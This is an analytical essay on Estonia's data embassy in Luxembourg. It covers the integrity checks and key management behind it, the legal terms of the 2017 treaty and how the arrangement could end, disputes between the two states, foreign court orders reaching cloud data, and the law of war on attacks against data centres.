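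To check that nobody has altered a copy, Estonia uses Keyless Signature Infrastructure (KSI), a system developed by the Estonian company Guardtime. KSI uses a hash function to turn each file, whatever its length, into a number of fixed length called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. KSI combines the fingerprints of many files in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single number is left. The operator records that number in a public calendar. Each file's owner gets a receipt with the other numbers needed to recalculate it from the file's fingerprint.

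In a toy version of the check, the fingerprints have two digits: 12 for the land register, 47 for the business register, 61 for the population register and 30 for the State Gazette. To combine two numbers, multiply the first by 3, add the second and keep the last two digits.

- Land and business registers: 3 × 12 + 47 = 83.
- Population register and State Gazette: 3 × 61 + 30 = 213, which leaves 13.
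- Both results together: 3 × 83 + 13 = 262, which leaves 62.

The calendar records 62, and the land register's receipt contains 47 and 13. Years later, Estonia retrieves the land register from Luxembourg and recalculates its fingerprint. If the fingerprint is still 12, the calculation using the numbers on the receipt gives 62 again. If someone has changed the owner of one farm and the fingerprint is now 19, the same steps give 4 and then 25, which does not match the calendar.

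A forger could easily match a two-digit fingerprint by adjusting the file until it produced the right number. Real fingerprints typically run to more than seventy digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. The check requires no secret key, which explains the word "keyless". The receipt contains fingerprints from the other registers, such as the business register's 47 in the example, but nobody can reconstruct a register from its fingerprint.

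KSI only detects a change to data after it has happened. It cannot keep an intruder out, hide the data or repair a damaged file, so e-Estonia overstates its protection in saying that it secures the data embassy against cyberattacks and crises. If a corrupt official altered a record in Tallinn before KSI took its fingerprint, the copy in Luxembourg would contain the false record and still pass every check.

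Even with an intact copy, a recovery would require Estonia's engineers to decrypt the data, load them into compatible software and reconnect the systems that check people's digital identity. The 2014 cloud trial had identified the failure of those systems as a weak point. Allan Allmere, the ministry adviser, told Cerulus and O'Regan that the data must remain readable and usable for decades, which means preserving or converting old software as well as old files.

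### Where the keys might be

The agreement lets Estonia use any encryption it likes, and Estonia presumably encrypts the population register before sending it abroad. But neither government has published which copies Estonia encrypts, how it does so or where it keeps the keys. Mikk Lellsaar, who headed the state cloud department at the economics ministry, told de Pommereau in 2017 that Estonia wanted to be sure "that the control is in our hands". This suggests that Luxembourg has no keys but doesn't prove it.

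Estonia has to choose where to keep the keys. If the only keys are in Tallinn, an invasion that destroys the registers could destroy the keys too, leaving the copies in Luxembourg unreadable. Keeping the keys in the Luxembourg room lets the servers restart by themselves after a power cut, but a thief who took all the equipment might get the keys along with the disks. Tamper-resistant hardware, which erases its keys when someone tries to open it, reduces that danger without removing it.

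Cryptographers have a standard solution to this, called secret sharing, in which several people each hold part of a key and a set number of them must combine their parts to recover it. Suppose the key is 7, and three officials each get one point on the line y = 7 + 4x, namely (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One official alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic.

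Estonia could keep one share of the key in Tallinn and two in embassies abroad, and could then lose any one share without losing the key. It is not publicly known whether Estonia does anything like this, and with good reason, since a published list of key holders would show attackers whom to target.

### A centre with no internet link that can run services

The Luxembourg parliamentary committee's report of November 2017 repeats the assurance that the centre would have no link to the internet. But e-Estonia describes the embassy as capable of "operating the most critical services", and Digital Watch describes it as a place to store and run selected systems. Public services run there would be of little use if nobody could reach them over the internet.

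The two descriptions are compatible if the room has a private line. Estonia budgeted for data links, and a leased line between Tallinn and Luxembourg can carry backups without making the servers reachable from the public internet. Officials on the private network could also use a register running in Luxembourg. To serve the public, Estonia would also need a gateway that accepts requests from the internet and passes approved ones along the private line. The gateway could normally be in Estonia, and in another country if Estonia were occupied. This is an inference from how such networks usually work, since neither the committee nor e-Estonia describes the connection.

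The descriptions also differ in purpose, since in 2017 the committee wanted to know how easily hackers could attack the room, while e-Estonia was advertising what the embassy could do. The embassy's actual use was more modest than advertised. One of Kolessova's interviewees recalled that Estonia had wanted to test whether it could switch live operations between the two countries. But Kolessova reports that Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030, a government strategy, described the embassy's functionality as limited and in need of further development.

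If Estonia opens the room to public traffic, even through a gateway, it will give up some of the isolation that reassured the committee. A backup that is offline most of the time is harder to attack than a live service, which has to accept requests from unknown users.

### The 2026 plan to keep services running

In November 2026, Estonian officials described a plan to keep core public services running from abroad even if a foreign army occupied the country. The plan is called *hukukindlus*, Estonian for resilience to catastrophe. Tõnu Grünberg, one of its architects, was until recently responsible for digital infrastructure and cybersecurity at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. He told Cerulus and O'Regan that all fundamental services must remain fully operational. *NATO state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia* (Cole, 2026) quotes the planners' scenario: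 "boots on the ground and we cannot operate."

Grünberg said the government is building applications on Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own platform, and is already transferring the system to the data embassy and other sites in Europe. Cole, summarizing the same reporting, writes that the part Estonia will send abroad is the state platform.

An application that relies on Azure's own database and login services will not run on Estonia's servers in Luxembourg unless developers replace those services. Estonia can, however, install its own platform on any suitable hardware it owns. Cole's version is therefore easier to carry out, but neither article explains how the applications would move.

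Commercial clouds also divide control differently from the Luxembourg room. On Azure, Microsoft controls the servers and the software that divides them among customers. Estonia controls its applications and accounts, and possibly the encryption keys. Foreign authorities may be able to give orders to the cloud company. In return, Estonia gets capacity in many places without building data centres there. According to de Pommereau, Estonia had accepted this arrangement for less critical data, such as information on its road system, years before the Luxembourg agreement.

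On 12 November 2026 an outage of Microsoft services hit companies and governments around the world. Cerulus and O'Regan cite it as a reason for states to use more than one supplier. Using several suppliers helps only if each can take over without the others. If the land register ran on Amazon's cloud but its users had to log in through a system on Azure, a failure at either company would make the register unusable.

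### If Luxembourg broke its word

Luxembourg has given no sign of wanting to break the treaty, but the treaty protects the room only if Luxembourg complies with it. The building's operators could still interfere with the room in several ways that locks and encryption would not prevent.

| What the host could do | Effect on secrecy | Effect on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | None, if the stored data are encrypted | Servers stop, and the copies go out of date |
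| Cut the network links | None | Updates stop, and nobody outside can use a live service |
| Tap the network links | Encrypted traffic stays unreadable, but its timing and volume are visible | None |
| Bar Estonian staff from the building | None | Remote work continues until something needs repair |
| Carry off the disks | None for now, if the disks are encrypted and the keys are elsewhere | Estonia loses that copy |
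| Tamper with running servers | Keys and readable data in memory may be exposed | Depends on what the intruder does |

Encryption protects the secrecy of data but not its availability. If someone steals an encrypted disk, Estonia loses that copy even if the thief can't read it. For the land register, which is mostly public record, losing the backup could be worse than having someone read it. For the population register, both would be serious.

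Encryption does not guarantee secrecy. A server normally needs the key while it processes data, so someone with physical access to a running machine may be able to extract the key from its memory. Confidential computing, which is more important for AI models, is designed to make that harder. A thief could also keep the encrypted disks for decades in the hope that someone breaks the cipher, and personal records can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

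The damage from a betrayal by Luxembourg would depend on what Estonia still had at home. While its own data centres are working, Estonia could lose the whole room in Luxembourg and start another copy elsewhere the following week. After an invasion, the Luxembourg copy might be the only complete one. Luxembourg would then have the most power over Estonia, which would be least able to respond.

Estonia could also lose access even if Luxembourg acted in good faith. Estonia has accused Russia of damaging undersea data cables in the Baltic, and RIA's *How to make public services more resilient* describes the agency's work on services that must keep running if a critical cable or power connection fails. If a cable break isolated Estonia, the data in Luxembourg would be safe and current as of the last transfer, but a doctor or police officer in Tallinn might not be able to use them.

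The remedy for these problems is to keep more copies in more places. Taimar Peterkop, then head of RIA, told Microsoft that Estonia's resilience came from "not having all our data in only one or two sites". Estonia originally planned three data embassies, two in Europe and one outside it. When Kolessova finished her thesis in 2023, only the Luxembourg one was operating, and one of her interviewees warned that a backup in a single location had limited value.

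### Tests of recovery

Neither government appears to have published a test in which Estonia rebuilt a register from the Luxembourg copy or ran a public service from the room. The closest public precedent is the 2014 trial on Microsoft's cloud, held several years before the room opened. Tyson Storch of Microsoft said on the company's blog that his team had checked how safely services could move to another location in an emergency (failover) and return afterwards (failback).

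Estonia's former chief technology officer told Kolessova that the state frequently tests the copies in Luxembourg. He gave no details, and a test could mean anything from comparing a copy's digital fingerprint to restarting the whole register. A drill could measure some of the embassy's effectiveness, although he thought this was possible only "when you have an active crisis". Estonia could block access to the land register's servers in Tallinn for a day, start the register from the Luxembourg copy, and time how long it takes until a notary can record a sale. It would not reproduce an invasion, but it would show whether the keys, the software and the identity checks work together.

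*Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemisel* (2026), an audit by Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll), offers some evidence of how the country handles drills in general. It examined how state services, including emergency calls and the state's own payments, would cope if data links failed. The auditors found that the responsible ministry had held exercises but had not always fixed the shortcomings they exposed. The treasury system behind the state's payments is one of the ten databases that Estonia copies to Luxembourg.

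## What the host must do, and how the arrangement can end

The 2017 agreement mostly lists things that Luxembourg must not do, but it also gives Luxembourg several active duties, because the data embassy would be of little use without power, guards and access. It defines these duties much less precisely than the ban on entry.

Under Article 2, Luxembourg must provide a working room, rent it to Estonia on terms agreed by the two governments' IT authorities, and give Estonia's authorised representative access. The duty to give access matters because Luxembourg controls the way to the room. If its guards turned an Estonian engineer away at the gate, they would break Article 2 but not Article 3's ban on entering the room.

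Article 4 requires Luxembourg to take "all appropriate measures" against intrusion or damage within its territory. Measures are appropriate if they match the protection that Luxembourg gives itself, so Estonia's protection depends on how well Luxembourg guards its own state data centres. For embassies, the Vienna Convention instead gives the host a "special duty" of protection, which can mean posting more police outside an embassy than outside any ministry.

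Luxembourg's government was more specific when it presented the bill. It told the Chambre des Députés that under Article 4 the physical security of the building and the room would meet NATO's standards. The agreement doesn't mention NATO, and a government's explanation to its own parliament does not add a term to a treaty. Luxembourg would still find it awkward to tell arbitrators that it had promised less. Physical security here means barriers, locks, guards and control over who comes in, so the standard would help prevent break-ins but would not protect against a missile strike.

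Article 6 gives the room priority when its communications fail, but only in cases of *force majeure*, which the agreement defines as an unforeseeable event that is beyond the two states' control and does not result from their error or negligence. A flood that destroys a cable duct would qualify. If Luxembourg's IT centre unplugged the wrong line, Estonia could not claim priority under this clause, but it could complain that the room was no longer in working condition.

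### What the text leaves out

The agreement sets no minimum share of the year for which power and connections must work, so "full working condition" could mean a few minutes of interruption a year or a few days. The agreement also has no clause on compensation. Under general international law a state must make good the damage it causes by breaking a treaty, so Estonia could still claim damages, but arbitrators would have to work out what a lost copy of the population register is worth. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) recommends that such agreements specify liability and responsibilities during a disruption.

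The lease and the service agreement may cover some of these terms, but neither document appears to be public. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the lease would set out the parties' obligations, and officials told the committee on 13 October 2017 that Estonia had just received the operational part of the deal. The deputies therefore approved the immunities without the operating terms in their file.

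The agreement also has no rule for a break in diplomatic relations, although the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has one for embassies. The omission is less serious than it looks, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, breaking off relations does not end a treaty unless the treaty cannot work without them. Luxembourg could argue that this agreement cannot work without them, because the preamble places it "within the framework of the diplomatic relations" between the two states and Estonia must name its representative through diplomatic channels. But states without relations routinely pass messages through a third country, and the server room can operate without an ambassador.

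### If Luxembourg gives notice

The agreement has no end date. Under Article 10, either state can terminate it by written notice, without giving a reason, and termination takes effect 24 months later. If Luxembourg gave notice on 1 February 2027, the room would remain inviolable until 1 February 2029, and Luxembourg would have to keep guarding it and letting Estonia's engineers in.

Two years is a reasonable time to move some servers, but Estonia would also need a new host and a new treaty. Counting from the memorandum of November 2016, the Luxembourg agreement took 18 months to enter into force, and the first databases took about two and a half years to reach the room. At that pace, Estonia would have new legal protection in time but would still be installing equipment when the old room closed. The process would probably be faster a second time because Estonia could reuse the treaty text,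 and it could store a temporary copy of the data elsewhere if its own data centres were still working.

The lease may be a weaker point than the notice period. Its first term was only five years, and Article 2 obliges Luxembourg to provide the room at a cost "set out in the conditions agreed upon" by the two authorities. Demanding ten times the old rent at renewal would not terminate the agreement. Estonia could argue that an absurd price amounts to refusing the room, but the agreement contains no price cap or formula to support that argument.

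Luxembourg could also try to leave sooner if Estonia seriously broke the agreement, for instance by launching cyberattacks from the servers. The 1969 convention allows a state to end a treaty for a material breach, but it must first give the other state at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

### If Luxembourg bars the door tomorrow

Suppose instead that on 1 February 2027 Luxembourg refuses to let Estonia's engineers into the building. Under Article 8, the dispute goes first to negotiation and then to three arbitrators. The article sets no period for negotiation, so in the table Estonia is assumed to give up on it after a month.

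| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Luxembourg bars entry, and negotiations begin |
| 1 March | Luxembourg receives Estonia's request for arbitration |
| 1 May | Deadline for each state to appoint one arbitrator |
| 1 June | If any of the three seats is still empty, either state may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill it |
| No deadline | The President makes the appointments |
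| No deadline | The arbitrators issue a final and binding award |

Each state appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose the third, who presides and may not be Estonian or Luxembourgish. The Court's President makes any missing appointment. If the President comes from either country or cannot act, the task passes to the Vice-President and then to the next most senior judge. Luxembourg can therefore delay a tribunal for the first four months by refusing to appoint anyone, but it can't prevent one from forming.

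The award would take much longer. Belgium and the Netherlands both wanted a ruling on the Iron Rhine, a disused railway, yet their arbitration took 22 months, from the agreement to arbitrate in July 2003 to the award in May 2005. At that pace, an award here would come around January 2029. Luxembourg could also give notice on the day it shut Estonia out, and the agreement would then expire at about the time Estonia won its case. The arbitrators could still award damages for the two years of exclusion, but an order to restore access would be of very little use by then.

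In such a case Estonia would most need an interim order requiring Luxembourg to let the engineers in while the arbitrators considered the dispute. The agreement doesn't mention interim measures. The tribunal adopts its own rules of procedure and could give itself the power to order them, but only once it has been formed. Other treaties fill this gap. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, a standing tribunal in Hamburg can issue interim orders before the arbitral tribunal is formed. Ireland used that procedure against the United Kingdom in November 2001 and got a modest order in under a month.

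### Whether two EU members may arbitrate

Luxembourg could also object that the arbitration is illegal. Under Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states may not take a dispute about the interpretation or application of the EU treaties to any forum the treaties do not provide for. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has enforced similar limits on arbitration in several cases, two of which resemble this one in different ways.

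Ireland took the United Kingdom to arbitration under the Convention on the Law of the Sea over the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory at Sellafield on the Irish Sea. The European Commission sued Ireland for doing so, and in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006) the CJEU held that Ireland had broken EU law. The European Community had joined the convention, so the clauses on marine pollution were part of Community law, and only the CJEU could decide a dispute between member states over whether one had broken them. The court also held that Ireland should have consulted the Community's institutions before starting the arbitration.

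The second case began with a claim by the Dutch insurer Achmea, which won €22.1 million from Slovakia in an arbitration under a 1991 investment treaty. In *Slowakische Republik v Achmea BV* (2018), the CJEU ruled that EU law forbids arbitration clauses of this kind in investment treaties between member states. According to its press summary, the court reasoned in part that the arbitrators might have to apply the law in force in the state concerned. In a member state, that includes EU law, and arbitrators cannot refer questions about it to the CJEU.

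The Court heard the *Achmea* case on 19 June 2017, the day before the two prime ministers signed the data embassy agreement. Estonia was one of the governments that submitted arguments. The clause in dispute, much like Article 8, gave each side two months to appoint an arbitrator and allowed three months to complete the tribunal. The Court ruled ten weeks before the agreement entered into force, and the two states left Article 8 unchanged.

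A dispute over whether an Estonian engineer may enter a room still differs from both cases, because the EU is not a party to the 2017 agreement and EU law has no rule on who may enter. The Iron Rhine arbitrators faced the same objection and went ahead after concluding that they could decide the case without interpreting EU law. However, Article 8 provides that "international and European Union law" governs the agreement, which gives arbitrators good reason to apply EU law.

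Whether Estonia could arbitrate would probably depend on the reason Luxembourg gave for closing the room. If it gave none, or complained about unpaid rent, Estonia probably could. If it claimed that EU data protection rules or sanctions required the closure, the dispute would depend on EU law and Estonia would be in Ireland's position. A host acting in bad faith would naturally choose a reason based on EU law. Even a weak objection would cause delay. The Commission sued Ireland in October 2003, and the judgment came in May 2006.

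Estonia could not simply sue Luxembourg in the EU's Court of Justice for barring an engineer. Member states can sue each other there for breaking the EU treaties, but Luxembourg would be breaking its bilateral agreement with Estonia. Such suits are rare in any event, as Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro noted in his opinion in the MOX case. A better route is Article 273 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets two member states submit a dispute to the Court by special agreement if it relates to the subject matter of the EU treaties. Austria and Germany put such a clause in their tax treaty, and the Court decided a case under it in September 2017.

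Estonia and Luxembourg could sign a special agreement of this kind without amending anything, because Article 8 already permits any "other agreed mode of settlement". The agreement would also fill the more serious gap, because the Court can order interim measures. They would have to sign it while they are on good terms, since Luxembourg would have little reason to agree once it had refused Estonia access. They could instead rewrite Article 8 by mutual written agreement under Article 9. The change would take effect thirty days after the last notice that domestic approval was complete.

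### Who may collect the servers

After termination, Article 10(4) allows Luxembourg to hand the archives, equipment and licences only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify that person, it must protect the contents as it protects its own archives and hand them over only to a "legal representative" of the Republic of Estonia. The agreement doesn't define this term, which presumably covers someone who can show authority to act for the state, even if Estonia never named that person to Luxembourg.

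Article 10(4) is an unusual clause for a hosting contract. It sets no deadline for Estonia to collect its servers and does not let Luxembourg sell or wipe them. An ordinary data centre returns a customer's property to whoever signed the lease, and may eventually sell it if nobody collects it. Estonia and Luxembourg evidently considered that Estonia might one day be unable to send anyone.

But the clause applies only after termination, and an invasion would not terminate the agreement. Suppose a foreign army occupies Estonia, the elected government escapes to Brussels, and the occupier installs a new administration in Tallinn. That administration writes to Luxembourg dismissing the authorised representative, naming its own and giving 24 months' notice. The same week, the government in Brussels confirms the old representative and asks for immediate access so that it can start the registers.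 Luxembourg must decide which letter comes from the Republic of Estonia, and the agreement contains no test for this. Arbitration would not help, since only a party can request it and the dispute is over who represents Estonia.

Host states had to make this choice in 1940. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia that June and annexed it in August, and Moscow then claimed the country's legations (small embassies), as well as the gold and other assets it held abroad. The hosts responded in very different ways:

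- **The United States** refused to recognise the annexation and froze Estonian assets. It went on dealing with Estonia's consulate general in New York, which Johannes Kaiv ran until his death in 1965 and Ernst Jaakson ran until Estonia regained independence in 1991. Both men had entered Estonia's foreign service before the occupation.
- **Britain** accepted Soviet control as a fact but not as lawful. It let the Estonian envoy, August Torma, keep a personal diplomatic status until he died in 1971. It also kept the Baltic states' gold and in the late 1960s used it to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, for which it compensated them after 1991.
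- **Sweden** gave the Estonian legation in Stockholm to the Soviet Union in 1940, along with Estonian gold. It too paid compensation after independence.

The legal title to the property was the same in every host country, but the hosts differed on whom they recognised as Estonia. Article 10(4) leaves that decision with Luxembourg.

The American case also shows the value of naming someone early. The United States never recognised the government in exile that Estonian politicians formed in Oslo in 1953. It dealt with diplomats whose authority came from the pre-invasion state. An authorised representative whom Estonia had notified to Luxembourg in peacetime would have the same kind of authority. Estonia could strengthen that authority by naming an office rather than a person, preferably an office already abroad, with an order of succession in case the holder is captured or dies. Article 10(2)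 requires only a diplomatic note for this. It is not publicly known whom Estonia has named.

Luxembourg would have stronger reasons than Sweden had to side with the government in exile. International law now requires states not to recognise as lawful a situation that another state has created by aggression, and Luxembourg would presumably be sitting beside that government's ministers in EU meetings. A nervous host could instead declare that it was unable to identify the representative and keep the servers locked. That would deny them to the occupier, perhaps for decades. This would be tolerable for an archive, but for a government in exile trying to pay pensions and issue passports, it would be nearly as bad as losing the servers. An occupier who obtained the disks without the encryption keys could do little with them.

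### Why Luxembourg has reason to comply

Estonia's rent, at most €300,000 a year in 2019, is too small for a state as wealthy as Luxembourg to be its reason for hosting the embassy. When deputies discussed the bill's economic effects in October 2017, the minutes in the Chambre des Députés file mention the country's reputation as a place to host the data of international institutions and foreign states. The committee's report calls Estonia's decision a sign of trust. Luxembourg has since used Estonia's example to attract a second state, Monaco, and advertises both on its public website. If it barred Estonia's engineers without a very good reason, every other client would have to consider whether Luxembourg might do the same to them.

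That motive would probably survive a change of government. The largest opposition party voted for the agreement in 2017, and the only two votes against it came from déi Lénk, a small left-wing party. More recently, the Luxembourg Embassy in Warsaw described the data embassy as an important project in digital resilience, although an embassy is unlikely to express doubts on its web page.

The two countries are also allies. In January 2024 Luxembourg committed €12 million towards renovating Estonia's Ämari Air Base, which NATO aircraft use to patrol Baltic airspace, according to the Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg Defence contributes 12 million euros to the renovation* (2024). That sum would cover at least forty years of Estonia's rent for the server room at the 2019 rate. A country that pays to defend Estonia's airspace would have little to gain from using its land register as leverage,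 though the payment doesn't prove that Luxembourg would protect the servers in a crisis.

EU membership protects the server room only indirectly, because no EU rule covers it specifically. Luxembourg and Estonia negotiate in Brussels every week on matters far more important than a server room, and Estonia could retaliate in any of those negotiations if Luxembourg breached the agreement.

How much these interests add to the treaty's protection depends on who threatens the data embassy. A judge hearing a creditor's claim, or a police officer with a warrant, is unlikely to consider Luxembourg's reputation as a data haven. The treaty stops them, and it works well because Luxembourg's courts can apply it the same day. The treaty is much weaker against a deliberate decision by Luxembourg's government, because arbitration would take about two years, might run into an objection under EU law, and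 could not stop the harm in the meantime. In that case, nearly all of the credibility of Luxembourg's commitment comes from what it would lose by breaking it.

Even then, the treaty makes a breach easier to recognise. If Luxembourg locked Estonia out and called it a disagreement with a tenant, Estonia could point to Article 2 of the treaty, which Luxembourg's prime minister signed. The treaty is less useful against slow obstruction. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a host can use regulatory delays or compliance checks to affect access or cost while the arrangement formally continues. For example, if Luxembourg began requiring six weeks of security clearance for every visit by an Estonian engineer, it could deny that it had breached the treaty, and its other clients might not notice.

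A host state's interests can also change faster than its treaties. Sweden had no dispute with Estonia in the summer of 1940, but it surrendered the Estonian legation within weeks of the Soviet annexation to placate the Soviet Union, a powerful neighbour.

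## What the agreement cannot stop: other states, foreign courts and attack

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Luxembourg has promised to stay out of Estonia's server room, but Russia, the United States and every other country have not. Austria's 2024 position paper, in the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit, calls data embassy agreements "only binding upon the parties involved". If a third state hacks the servers, orders a company to hand over a copy or bombs the building, Estonia has to rely on other law.

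According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Mando Rachovitsa looks for third states' obligations in diplomatic law, the principle of sovereignty, and international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Of these, diplomatic law probably protects Estonia the least.

### Spying and sabotage by a third state

If the data centre still has no link to the internet, a foreign intelligence service can't attack it directly from abroad. It would have to go through the Estonian network that sends the copies, or hide malicious code in a supplier's update.

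The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a handbook by independent experts, edited by Schmitt, is the most detailed guide to the law on such an intrusion. It is unofficial and does not bind states. Under its Rule 39, computers on the premises of an embassy or consulate are inviolable, as the premises are, and most of the experts thought this rules out remote hacking as well as physical entry. Rule 41 extends inviolability to a mission's electronic archives, documents and official correspondence.

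The handbook's experts disagreed about which states these rules bind. Jensen's article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) reports that they split evenly on whether third states must respect a mission's premises. A majority thought that third states must respect its archives, although according to the Interactive Toolkit, opinion was divided on archives stored on private servers. The handbook is firmer about messages in transit to or from a mission, and prohibits both the host and third states from intercepting them, as Raab-Gray and Marelli point out.

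The wording of the Vienna Convention explains much of this disagreement. Article 22 forbids "the agents of the receiving State" to enter an embassy but does not mention anyone else's agents. Article 24 makes archives inviolable "wherever they may be", which suggests that other states must respect them too, since a mission's papers may be outside the host country. But Article 40(3) requires third states to protect official correspondence in transit, which would be unnecessary if they already had to respect all of a mission's documents. *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity* relies on Article 40(3) to conclude that third states may spy on a mission's stored archives.

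Estonia gains little from either reading, because these rules cover only diplomatic missions and consulates, and the server room is neither. Luxembourg agreed to treat the data as inviolable archives anyway, but its promise does not bind Russia. In this respect, the hard drives Estonia used to send to its embassies had a better claim to protection, because they were at least on the premises of a mission.

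Sovereignty is more promising, because it doesn't depend on how the room is classified. A state that damages the servers may be violating Luxembourg's sovereignty, whoever owns them, because they are in Luxembourg. Austria went further in its paper, saying that destroying government data in a data embassy may violate the sovereignty of both the host and the guest. Austria was the first state to say so, according to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*.

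Austria's statement covers the destruction of data. An intruder who copies the population register and leaves it intact is in a much better legal position. Under the handbook's Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be. Jensen reports that most of the experts thought remotely extracting data broke no rule of international law. States disagree about this too. Just Security lists Canada, New Zealand and the United States among those that consider pure espionage outside international law, while China rejects it and Costa Rica thinks it can sometimes breach sovereignty. Austria gives the example of a hacked foreign ministry that has to shut down its whole system to clean it.

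A recent British judgment supports the broader view of sovereignty. Two Bahraini dissidents in London sued Bahrain, alleging that it had infected their computers with spyware, and Bahrain claimed immunity. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), three of the five judges held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain and interferes with its territorial sovereignty. They compared it to setting off an explosion there with a remotely controlled drone. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the effects are in London.

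The judgment would be of limited use to Estonia. It interprets a British statute, and the immunity exception the dissidents relied on requires personal injury or damage to property. If someone secretly copied a state's register, the state might be unable to show either. The case also did not involve diplomatic protection. The former British ambassador Antony Stokes notes in Ambassador at Large's *Immunity in cyberspace* (2026) that courts have not yet tested diplomatic immunity in cyberspace.

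Even with a clear rule on its side, Estonia would have to prove who carried out the attack. According to Jensen, the experts thought that tracing an attack to a government's computers is usually not enough, because attackers can hijack or imitate them. If Estonia had proof, it could take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Most of the experts would allow only the injured state to take them. Estonia argued in 2019 that allies may do so too, but won little support at first.

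Keeping the data abroad could help here. If Austria is right that wiping the servers wrongs both states, Luxembourg would itself be an injured state and could respond to Russia without relying on Estonia's theory. If the majority of the experts are right about mere copying, both states could only protest, expel diplomats or take other unfriendly but lawful steps.

### Foreign courts and the companies that hold data

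*Data Extraterritoriality* explains that a state may generally use its enforcement powers only on its own territory, so a court in New York can't send a bailiff to Luxembourg. But the court can order a company under its jurisdiction to retrieve data from abroad.

The United States put this power into statute after a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 a judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to hand over those it stored in Dublin. The Supreme Court was still considering the case when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Investigators still need legal process, which for the content of messages generally means a warrant.

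The act also lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. Raab-Gray and Marelli count two such agreements by early 2025, with the United Kingdom and Australia. They also warn that some of these laws let a government forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order. A customer with a valid claim to immunity might then never learn that it needed to assert it.

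The International Committee of the Red Cross's agreement with Luxembourg requires Luxembourg to make clear in any such data-sharing agreement that the organisation's data are excluded. Estonia's agreement, which is five years older, has no such clause.

The omission matters little for the server room. Estonia owns the servers and a Luxembourg state agency provides the building, so a US court has no American provider to order. Selling Estonia a server does not give Dell control over the data on it. But a US court could order Microsoft or Amazon to disclose data from the applications that Estonia is building on Azure and Amazon Web Services, because those companies hold their customers' data. European law might protect some of it. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international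 agreement, although the regulation leaves room for other legal grounds for transfer. Microsoft or Amazon could face one law requiring disclosure and another restricting it, and Estonia could not be sure which the company would obey.

Encryption gives Estonia protection that does not depend on the company's choice. What a provider can hand over depends on who has the key:

| Where the key is | What the company can hand over |
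|---|---|
| With the company | Readable data |
| In the company's key service, under Estonia's settings | Possibly readable data, because the company's machines can use the key |
| Only with Estonia, which encrypts before uploading | Unreadable data, plus account records such as login times |
| With Estonia, but released to the company's servers to run an application | Unreadable data from the disks, but readable data may be in memory |

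Suppose Estonia encrypts the population register in Tallinn, uploads it to Amazon and never gives Amazon the key. Amazon could fully comply with a US order by handing over the encrypted file, which US investigators couldn't read without the key. The CLOUD Act doesn't change this, because agreements under it may not require providers to be able to decrypt data. Investigators would need to get the key from Estonia, which has immunity as a foreign state.

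Holding the encryption key works well for a backup, which nobody needs to read until a crisis. It works least well for live services, which Estonia most wants to keep running after an invasion. It also would not help if the US government told Amazon to close Estonia's account. Export controls on AI raise the same problem.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

In March 2026, during the Iran war, drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. Nighat (2026), in the commentary *Data embassies*, writes that the loss of the data centres froze airports, shut the stock market and stalled businesses. The commentary does not give the number of sites hit or the length of the outages. Some of the shutdowns may have had other causes, since airports and stock exchanges also close when drones are overhead.

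Before these strikes, ballistic missiles had targeted Ukrainian government data centres at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Ukraine then moved data and services out of danger, largely through emergency arrangements with technology companies. Estonia at least negotiated legal protection for its data embassy in peacetime.

Humanitarian law protects data centres in the same way as other buildings. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an attacker may strike an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Any object that fails either condition is a civilian object. Many states that never joined the protocol accept this test as customary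 law.

A data centre that holds only pension records is protected from attack. If an army starts using a data centre to select targets, the centre becomes a lawful target, even if most of its customers are hospitals and shops. The attacker must still take precautions, and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. How far a hospital's loss of its records counts as civilian harm is disputed. The legality of the March strikes depends largely on what the data centres were doing for armed forces at the time, which Nighat does not discuss.

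Most of Estonia's ten databases, including the land register and the State Gazette, are plainly civilian. An enemy could argue that others have a military use, because a population register helps a state find reservists and a treasury system pays soldiers. It would have more trouble showing that destroying them brought a definite military advantage. An attacker gains very little by destroying a spare copy while the originals in Estonia still work, but it would gain more if Estonia began running its government from the room in Luxembourg.

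If Estonia moved a military system into the room, it might turn part of a Luxembourg state data centre into a lawful target without Luxembourg knowing. This would also affect the other tenants.

The law is less settled on attacks that erase data without damaging machines. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought data are not an "object", so wiping a civilian register might not count as attacking a civilian object. The Red Cross disagrees because deleting essential civilian records can hurt people more than destroying a building. If the experts are right, it would be easier to condemn a missile strike on the server room than malware that erased every disk in it.

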